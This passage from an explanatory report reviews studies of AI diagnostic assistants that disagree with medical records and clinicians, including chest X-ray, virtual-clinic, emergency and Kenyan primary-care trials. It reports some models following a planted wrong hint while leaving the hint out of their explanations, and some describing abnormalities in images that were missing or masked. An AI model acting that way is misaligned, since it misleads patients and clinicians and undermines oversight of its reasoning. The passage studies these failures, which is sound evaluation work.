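In newer X-ray data, even experts often disagreed. For *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists from 71 countries interpreted about 50,000 chest X-rays, many of which had several readers. On a test set of 300 images, the average disagreement about whether a finding was present was 31.8% between radiologists and 32.3% between radiologists and three AI models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5).

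Despite these averages, the models may have been worse than the radiologists, because a model and a radiologist can each disagree with a colleague a third of the time for very different reasons. When other radiologists rated the written reasoning without knowing who had produced it, they gave the radiologists 4.88 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the models between 3.83 and 4.19.

Agreement is also stronger evidence for some findings than for others. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, radiologists scored 0.92 for a collapsed lung but only 0.30 for pneumonia. If the record lists "pneumonia" on the basis of one X-ray report, whether a second reader agrees may depend largely on how that reader uses the word.

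A model can agree with a report without examining the image. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray but didn't attach one. All four described abnormalities every time, and some of those would match a real patient's report by chance. In another test, the researchers blacked out the part of the image that showed the abnormality, and MedGemma 1.5 still reported it in 47.4% of cases.

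Agreement rates from one hospital may not apply at another. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' error rates differed between institutions even for the same radiographic finding. The paper counted errors against each institution's own reference labels, and it states that this measures agreement with those labels, not clinical correctness. A developer who advertises "95% agreement with patients' records" should likewise state that the figure doesn't measure whether the advice is clinically correct.

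### What the stated reasons can show

An assistant can copy a diagnosis of asthma from an entry in the record, then give convincing reasons for it without mentioning that entry. It may then seem to have reached the diagnosis independently. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Checking those reasons against the record doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful.

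Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* by adding a known cause for the models' answers. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, 100 medical exam questions, then asked them again with a hint such as "The correct answer is option B" when option B was wrong.

The models chose the wrong option given in the hint in 74 to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others.

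Adding a hint to the question gives stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations than removing concepts one by one. Nothing else in the question changed, so the hint was almost certainly why most of the answers switched to the hinted option. If the explanation for a switched answer cites only the patient's symptoms, it leaves out the main cause of that answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also removed the passages behind each reasoning step, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. That result has the same weakness as Bolla and colleagues' test, because the remaining evidence may have been enough to support the answer. Their finding that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right ones wrong is weaker still, because each model had got only 8 to 14 questions wrong before the removals.

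Patients may not be able to judge how good an answer is from its explanation. In a small comparison of answers to real patients' questions, five physicians rated some models clearly above others, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well.

A model may well follow a documented diagnosis less often than a hint that claims to give the correct answer. A designer could measure how often the model follows the diagnosis in the record, using patients whose true illness later tests confirmed. The software would make two copies of each record, one with the correct diagnosis and the other with a plausible wrong one, leaving the symptoms and test results the same.

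The assistant's rates of agreement with the listed diagnosis, in copies where it is correct and in copies where it is wrong, then give the two percentages the formula needs. If the assistant agreed with 95% of the correct diagnoses and 60% of the wrong ones, its agreement would raise an 85% chance that the diagnosis is right to only 90%. The drugs in each copy would also have to fit the listed diagnosis, or the assistant could infer the asthma from the inhaler.

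One copy of the 58-year-old's record could list asthma and another chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with an inhaler that suits either disease. If the assistant attributed the breathlessness to whichever disease the record listed, a message such as "this is consistent with your medical record" would falsely reassure the patient.

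## Which is right when the assistant and the record disagree

Suppose an assistant that hasn't seen the 58-year-old's asthma entry suggests heart failure. The record, the assistant, both or neither may be right. Until someone examines the patient, the best guide is how often such entries are wrong and how often the assistant is wrong.

### How often records are wrong

Many patients can now read their doctors' notes, and some find mistakes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients of three US health systems in 2017. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors. About four in ten of those patients thought the mistake was serious, and 480 (2% of all readers) called it very serious.

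The researchers could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. Of these, 28% mentioned a diagnosis, 24% the medical history and 14% medications or allergies. One patient's notes listed lung cancer, which the patient had never had. Another patient found an infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. In 23 cases, patients said the notes described somebody else.

Surveys elsewhere have found very different rates of patient-reported errors. Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023), in *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, surveyed Swedish patients in early 2022 as they opened their records online. Among those who had recently received mental health care, 51% reported errors, compared with 36% of the others. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* found a rate of 21% among mental health patients in Estonia. *Assessment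 of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found a rate of 12% in a survey of 210 patients.

Part of the difference may come from how much people read. In the US survey, 10% of patients who had read one note reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Nearly half of the Swedish mental health patients had opened their records more than 20 times that year. Patients who had found a mistake may also have been more willing to respond, and only 22% of the invited US patients did. Nobody checked their reports against the facts, so some of the reported mistakes may be differences of opinion with the doctor.

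Patients also can't recognise every kind of mistake. They usually know whether they have had an operation, but not whether their wheeze is asthma. The surveys are therefore better evidence about medical history, drugs and allergies than about diagnoses.

For diagnoses, studies in which physicians reviewed cases are more useful. The reviews described earlier found diagnostic errors in 7% and 15% of adult medical inpatients, and real changes of diagnosis in about 8% of the Swiss emergency patients. But none of these figures measures how often a problem list is wrong, and a list may combine a hospital team's conclusions with one doctor's guess from years ago.

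Mistakes in the record can also last a long time, partly because clinicians copy old notes into new ones. Some patients in the survey by Bell and colleagues had also asked repeatedly for corrections without success, and in Sweden about four in ten patients who found a problem did nothing about it.

### How the error rate changes the answer

The share of wrong diagnoses in the record has a large effect on which side to believe. Suppose, as before, that an assistant that hasn't seen the documented diagnosis disagrees with 20% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that when it disagrees with a wrong diagnosis, it names the correct one three-quarters of the time. For 1,000 patients with one documented diagnosis each, the results would be:

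| Documented diagnoses that are wrong | Disagreements | Record is right | Assistant is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 230 | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| 15% | 290 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| 40% | 440 | 27% | 55% | 18% |

The assistant is equally good in every row. But when 5% of the documented diagnoses are wrong, the record is right in most disagreements, because there are so many correct diagnoses for the assistant to dispute by mistake. With these numbers, the assistant is more likely to be right than the record only if more than a quarter of the documented diagnoses are wrong.

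A referral can be worthwhile even when the record is probably right. In the first row, a disagreement means a 17% chance that the documented diagnosis is wrong, which is far above the 2.9% referral threshold calculated earlier for serious harm.

### Virtual visits where the AI and the physician differed

A study at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the United States, provides data on disagreements between an AI and physicians. Patients first answer about 25 questions from an AI system built by K Health. The system combines the answers with the patient's health record and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

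Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025), compared the two sets of recommendations in 461 visits from the summer of 2024. They counted a visit as an agreement only if the AI and the physician had the same group of diagnoses, drug and dose, kinds of test, and referrals. If both diagnosed a bladder infection but only one ordered a urine culture, the visit counted as a disagreement. The AI and the physician agreed in 262 visits (56.8%) and differed in 199.

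Experienced physicians rated the AI's advice and the treating physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They reviewed every visit where the two disagreed and a random 85 where they agreed, and the researchers weighted this sample to represent all 461 visits. The AI's advice was better in 20.8% of visits, the physician's decisions were better in 11.3%, and the two were equal in 67.9%.

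Those percentages include the visits where the two sides agreed. If the reviewers gave both sides equal scores in all of those visits, the 199 disagreements would divide as follows:

| Better advice | Visits | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 96 | 48% |
| Physician | 52 | 26% |
| Neither | 51 | 26% |

The published scores suggest that this assumption is nearly right. In about 111 of the 461 visits, the two sides had unequal scores and at least one was rated inadequate or potentially harmful. Zeltzer and colleagues separately counted such visits among the disagreements and also got 111, so almost none can have been visits where the two sides agreed. Only the other 37 or so unequal scores, all between "optimal" and "reasonable", could have come from agreements.

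Among the 111 more serious cases, the AI did better in 71 and the physician in 40. Always following the AI would therefore have worked better than always following the physician, but it would also have meant following inadequate or potentially harmful advice in the 40 visits where the physician had a better plan. In about 25 other visits, the reviewers gave both the AI and the physician one of the two lowest ratings.

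Physicians and the AI tended to make different mistakes. Physicians most often lost points for skipping tests, departing from guidelines (for example, by prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection) or not sending a patient for an in-person examination. The AI sent some patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. It also did worse when patients told the physician something different from what they had typed. In one case, it overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and got breathless lying flat.

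An incorrect AI diagnosis was the main reason for the difference in only 4.4% of the 111 cases, so the study is better evidence about tests, treatments and referrals than about whose diagnosis to believe.

The AI's advantage also depended on the complaint. For urinary symptoms, its advice was better in 40.8% of visits and the physician's in 9.2%. Without those visits, the AI's advice would be better in about 59 visits and the physician's in about 44, compared with 96 and 52 across all visits.

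There are several reasons to doubt that the AI's lead would be as large elsewhere:

- The reviewers knew which advice came from the AI. They also read transcripts instead of watching the videos, so they could have missed something the physician saw.
- The top rating required advice that followed guidelines, and the AI's developers had built rules from guidelines into it.
- K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped to carry out the review.
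- The researchers chose symptoms for which the AI had already proved accurate. They also left out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its advice because it wasn't sure whether the patient needed emergency care.
- Nobody followed the patients to see whose advice would have worked out better.

Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, so it is also unclear how many of them read it. Some of those who disagreed with the advice may have considered and rejected it, while others may not have seen it and might have changed their minds if they had.

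At Cedars-Sinai, the AI was compared with a physician who had just talked to the patient and knew about the current symptoms. A connected assistant is instead compared with an old problem-list entry, written by someone who didn't know about those symptoms, so it might do better. But whoever wrote the entry may have examined the patient in person.

### Second opinions on emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared second opinions from OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internists on 76 real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The table shows how often their lists included the right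 diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. On admission, it was ahead of the first internist by only two patients, 62 to 60. Both the model and the internists did much better on admission than at the nurse's assessment, so a diagnosis recorded in a patient's first minutes in hospital deserves less trust than one from later in the stay.

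Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. They could seldom guess whether a list came from a person or a model, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result. Their first scores matched only 54% of the time, but the scale had five levels, so some of the differences may have been small.

The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports that the two graders had also decided what the right diagnosis was, by reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits. This is a sensible way to use information that arrived later. But if the hospital never discovered that its diagnosis was wrong, a list that repeated it would count as correct.

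Some of the model's success could have come from repeating what the treating doctors already suspected. The information from the nurse's assessment included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the doctors' own assessment and plan. The two internists saw the same material, so the comparison with them was still fair.

The study also didn't report how often the treating doctors were right when the model disagreed with them. Even for the model and the first internist, the accuracy figures don't show how often each was right when they disagreed. At the nurse's assessment, the model was right for 51 patients and the internist for 42, so the model alone was right for nine more patients than the internist alone. Those counts could be 9 and 0, which would mean the model was right every time only one of them was, or 34 and 25, which would mean the internist was right in 42% of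 those cases.

In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said it showed that the models' diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data, but did not show that using them improves care. He thinks their most obvious use is to identify when doctors may be heading in the wrong direction, through an electronic trigger or a second opinion.

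OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, so current assistants may well do better on the same patients. The test also used only text, so neither the model nor the two internists could see how ill a patient looked or hear how hard they were breathing, as a doctor in the room could.

### What a human second opinion adds

A second doctor who reviews a diagnosis may confirm it, refine it or replace it. A refinement, such as tracing heart failure to a faulty valve, doesn't mean the first doctor was wrong. Replacing "asthma" with "heart failure" suggests that one of the doctors made a mistake, but it could be the second doctor.

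A second opinion can be wrong. Even with the admission notes, the two Boston internists left the right diagnosis off their lists for 21% and 30% of the patients. They might have done better if they had examined the patients, as doctors giving a second opinion often do.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) points out that specialists also disagree quite often about the same evidence. It cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses matched 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells. In another study, pathologists who looked at the same atypia slides twice agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. A second pathologist changing a diagnosis of atypia is therefore weak evidence that the first one made a mistake.

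Results from second-opinion clinics are also hard to apply to other patients, because the clinics' patients aren't typical. People tend to seek a second opinion when a treatment has failed, the disease is rare or someone has proposed a major operation. Doctors refer patients when they are unsure. A clinic could therefore replace a large share of its patients' diagnoses even if most diagnoses in the wider population were right.

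The earlier table shows that if 40% of the diagnoses at a referral clinic were wrong, an assistant would be right in 55% of its disagreements with the record. The same assistant would be right in only 13% of them among patients whose diagnoses were wrong 5% of the time. A company that tested its assistant at the clinic could therefore lead ordinary users to believe it far too often when it disagrees with their records.

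Second opinions also come later than first ones. By then, the disease may have progressed or new test results may have arrived, so the second doctor can reach a better diagnosis without being more skilled. And unless a later test shows which diagnosis was correct, a study may count the specialist as right by default.

People who question a health assistant probably fall between these groups. Someone asking about the side effects of a familiar tablet may have no reason to doubt the diagnosis. The 58-year-old is asking because of a new symptom, which makes an error or gap in the record more likely. A designer should therefore estimate the error rate from patients who asked similar questions, not from all records or referral clinics.

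### When physicians disagree about the right answer

The comparisons so far assume that somebody can say which advice was better. Borgohain and Mariathas used data from HealthBench to test how far physicians agree on such judgements. In that data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an AI answer to a health question met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion.

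The physicians gave different marks in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the marks were "met". Two people who marked answers at random, but used "met" that often, would disagree only about 35% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians scored about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in marks to the individual cases and describe the disagreement as largely structural. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between individual physicians for only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement.

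The model had no separate term for the answer being judged, so the 81.8% also includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers, on which physicians may agree completely. It therefore doesn't measure disagreement, and the 22.5% is more useful. Most cases had only two physicians, so the data also can't show whether a split came from a real difference of opinion or a careless mark.

Missing information did make disagreement more common. Another group of physicians had labelled many of the questions by type of uncertainty. When a question lacked context or was ambiguous, the physicians gave different marks in 28.0% of cases. When the medical evidence was uncertain, the figure was 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. This may be because physicians often agree that a question has no clear answer and that the AI should say so.

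This suggests that an assistant should ask for missing facts before anyone decides whether it or the record is right. If the 58-year-old mentions that the inhaler has never helped, a doctor who favoured asthma and one who favoured heart failure may come closer to agreeing. But the labels for uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even with better questions.

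Disagreement among reviewers also affects how to read the Cedars-Sinai results. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two reviewers' scores were so far apart that a third reviewer had to join them. Random mistakes by reviewers would tend to make a real difference look smaller. The AI was rated better in about 65% of the visits where reviewers favored one side. If they had picked the wrong side at random in 20% of those visits, the AI would actually have been better in about 75%. A bias for or against the AI could move the result either way, and adding more visits wouldn't remove that bias.

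A disagreement about a plain fact, such as a laboratory value, doesn't depend on medical opinion. Other questions, such as whether a patient with mild symptoms should see a doctor in three days or seven, may have no single right answer even when all the facts are known. Studies that count one side as right in every disagreement treat these two kinds of disagreement alike.

Diagnoses often fall between those extremes, because a test may settle the question later. For the 58-year-old, a breathing test and a heart scan could support asthma, heart failure or both. If both tests were normal, both diagnoses would be less likely, and the doctor would have to consider a diagnosis found in neither the record nor the assistant's suggestions.

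## Whether acting on disagreement helps patients

A warning about the asthma diagnosis helps the 58-year-old only if somebody reads it, acts on it and is right to do so. Even then, the patient might have got better without it. None of the studies described here followed patients whose records conflicted with an assistant's suggestions, so the closest evidence comes from clinics and hospitals where software flagged a possible problem with a clinician's decision.

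### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of medical training and a supervised year in practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built into Penda's record software. It sends the clinical officer's entries, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check them for mistakes.

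With the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get an opinion, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs by itself. It checks the entries whenever the clinician finishes one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The model then returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

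- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

The clinician can dismiss even a red alert without changing anything.

Penda defined the levels, with examples, in the model's instructions, then adjusted them after clinicians had tried the tool. Red was for problems with a high probability or severity of harm, an informal version of the expected-harm rule. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were often reasonable, but to act on all of them, clinicians would have had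 to drastically change how they wrote notes, so Penda made the rule more lenient.

Other problems came from the setting or the software. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In testing, dismissing one red alert could trigger a new check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

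Unlike a patient's assistant, AI Consult compares the clinician's plan with entries from the same visit, so the information is minutes old instead of years old. Its warnings also go to someone who can examine the patient immediately. In both respects it is more like HyperCritic, the Dutch program that commented on GPs' treatment of high blood pressure, than like a chatbot connected to a record.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

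Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last result in at least one category was still red. It could also calculate this share for clinicians without the tool, because the software ran silently during their visits and stored the alerts they would have seen.

At first the alerts made little difference. Clinicians in both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red. Some clinicians with the tool weren't seeing the alerts, partly because the software was slow, and others ignored them. Penda made the tool faster and began coaching. Colleagues explained how to use it, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with other clinicians'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

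A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment, but sometimes also by adding a sentence to the notes. The falling rate therefore doesn't prove that care improved. Better evidence comes from independent physicians who rated the visits without knowing about the tool. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error, depending on the last colour in that category:

| Category | Green | Yellow | Red |
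|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

For diagnosis, an error was more than twice as likely with a red result as with a green one. But physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the red cases, and they found an error in a fifth of the green cases. For tests, the clinician could learn nothing useful from the colour.

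*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of the same tool and describes in more detail what clinicians did. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. They considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinical officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

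The reviewers judged that the software's advice was usually good and that clinicians often failed to make full use of it. They may have been too harsh on the clinicians, though, because they couldn't know everything that happened in the room and may have misunderstood a clinician's aim, as the specialist did with the Dutch GP. One Penda clinician complained about getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after writing in the notes that the patient was vomiting everything.

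Following every red alert would also have meant acting on the 4% that were bad. Whether that is acceptable depends on the advice. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, but stopping a medicine the patient needs could do a lot.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda and OpenAI, compared visits from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the figures in its table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859 visits in the AI group, while the paper lists 20,589. Both differences are 270 visits, so someone probably swapped two digits.

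A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main results come from the period after coaching began:

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22 to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1 to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7 to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7 to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, the two sets of figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Treatment errors included everything from the wrong drug to missing advice about follow-up, so the high rate is less alarming than it sounds.

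Coaching seems to have mattered. In the first month, before coaching began, the reduction was only 6% for diagnostic errors and 4% for treatment errors, and either could have been due to chance. But Penda also repaired the software during that month, so the repairs may explain some of the later improvement.

One of the ratings' two weaknesses is that physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But as with the Cedars-Sinai reviewers, random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, so it doesn't explain the tool's advantage.

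The second weakness might explain the improvement. The physicians judged each visit from the clinician's notes, and the tool made those notes longer. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, the clinician would look careless, and an alert that prompted the missing sentence would seem to have improved the examination. Longer notes may be why the history category improved most, but they are less likely to explain a change from the wrong antibiotic to no antibiotic.

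The improvement was even larger when language models rated the same visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may have arisen because another language model had already been checking the clinicians' notes. If so, some of the extra improvement came from meeting language models' criteria rather than from treating patients better.

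Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

A patient's opinion can also be a poor measure of how good the treatment was. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient who expects an antibiotic for a cold may be happier to get one, so software that prevents the prescription could make the patient less satisfied.

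Penda's staff reported 12 cases of actual or possible harm during the study, including two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The software, which was running without showing its alerts to the clinician, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the group with the tool, although the software had recommended oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, which were unreliable at the time.

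These cases show how acting on a disagreement might save a life. However, about 40% of all visits without the tool ended with a red alert outstanding, so finding one before a death isn't surprising in itself. The match between the advice and the danger matters more, but the staff who reviewed the cases knew the outcomes, and nobody can be sure that the advice would have saved the patients.

### No clear benefit in the randomised trial

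Agweyu and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and being harmed, even fatally, by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

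| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed neither a benefit nor a harm. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which is the adjusted figure.

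An adjustment can reverse a result if the two groups were split differently between clinics. In the trial, the Pipeline clinic had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman had 401 without and 1,088 with. As an invented example, suppose the tool lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients, and from 1% to 0.75% at a second clinic. If 60% of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic, but only a third of those without it do, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 2.0% without, so the tool looks slightly worse even though it helps at both clinics. The adjustment is meant to correct for this kind of imbalance.

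The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, if the drop was real. Halving failures was a lot to expect from a tool that had reduced diagnostic errors by 16%.

If treatment failures had also fallen by 16%, from 2% to about 1.7%, the trial would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting the drop. It would have needed around 90,000 patients for an 80% chance. These rough estimates allow for patients sharing the same clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

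The figures for death and hospital admission are even less certain, and are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly twice the odds. The researchers attributed no serious events to the tool, but they warn that the trial was not designed to show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

### Why better decisions may not show up in patients' health

The trial's reviewers also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness. The reviewers didn't know whether a clinician had used AI, according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

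Together with the 2025 study, this is fairly good evidence that the tool improved clinicians' notes, but the evidence that it improved the care they gave is weaker. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may sometimes have been rating the model's writing. The researchers found no clear differences in particular decisions, such as whether a feverish patient received the right antibiotic treatment or a malnourished child was referred to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed moderate improvements.

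Even better treatment may not change the outcome, because most people with a cold or a mild stomach infection recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in the Birmingham announcement. If 98% of patients do well without the tool, it can help only the other 2%, and some of those will have problems that no clinician could have prevented.

The choice of outcome matters too. Michigan Public reported on a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The boy is now on medication and may need surgery.

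If Njeri had sent him home, his cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and a trial like this one could then have counted the visit as a success. It could do the same when a doctor misses high blood pressure or diabetes, because the missed diagnosis may do no visible harm for years. For the 58-year-old, two weeks might be long enough for untreated heart failure to get worse, but not for a doctor to find the cause, begin treatment and see the full benefit.

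The two studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. The 2025 result came from a period of intensive coaching, whereas the trial added no incentives. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so if any clinicians in its control group had used AI Consult before, they may have kept habits they learned from it. During the earlier study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so some were apparently learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts.

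The reviewers judged 92% of the red alerts in the trial appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice. A better model would help most by finding problems that GPT-4o missed, but it wouldn't by itself make clinicians more willing to act.

### Asking radiologists to look again

Breast-cancer screening offers clearer evidence that a second look can find real disease. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 screening sites in Germany, where two radiologists normally read each woman's scans. The AI software labelled some scans normal and others suspicious, and left a scan unlabelled when its confidence was low.

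It also had a "safety net". According to Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI*, when a radiologist had judged a scan normal but the software classified it as suspicious, the software highlighted the area so that the radiologist could look again. This is similar to comparing an assistant's own diagnosis with the one in the record, because the radiologist had already formed an opinion.

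The review article *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* reports that, of 463,094 women, 260,739 had scans that radiologists read with the AI's help. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI, 17.6% more than without it. That implies they found about 5.7 per 1,000 without the AI, a difference of roughly one cancer per 1,000 women. They also called back a smaller share of women for further tests when they used the AI.

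The safety net explains only part of the increase. The software also marked scans as normal, which may have left radiologists more time for the difficult ones. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups of scans may have differed in other ways. If the groups were otherwise alike, the AI would account for about 260 extra cancers found among the women in its group.

An earlier project used AI only to flag disagreements. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added a commercial AI system as an extra reader after the usual two radiologists. If it flagged a scan, the case went to a further human review. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 cases across three stages of the rollout. The radiologists had already finished their normal readings, which makes it easier to attribute the additional detections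 to the AI's flags. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the software.

Finding more breast cancers doesn't always help women live longer, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and treating those does only harm. CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* reports that the German researchers still need to follow up two outcomes that are more informative than the detection rate: the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and how advanced cancers are when later rounds find them. If the AI finds dangerous cancers early, both should improve.

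Patients' records are a harder case than breast scans, for several reasons:

- A scan contains the evidence itself, and the radiologist can look at it again within a minute. The word "asthma" on a problem list is only somebody's conclusion, so checking it may require an appointment and a breathing test.
- The software answers one narrow question about a scan. A health assistant could suggest any of thousands of diagnoses.
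- A biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious area is cancer. There may be no equally decisive test for the cause of a patient's tiredness.
- Screening programmes already have staff and procedures for a further review. A patient with a warning from a chatbot has to find a doctor who will take it seriously.

The screening results show that acting on disagreement can work when the second look is quick, skilled and based on the original evidence. Referring the 58-year-old for a heart scan would have some of these advantages, while a referral to a doctor who only rereads the problem list would have none.

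### When the radiologist and the software still disagree

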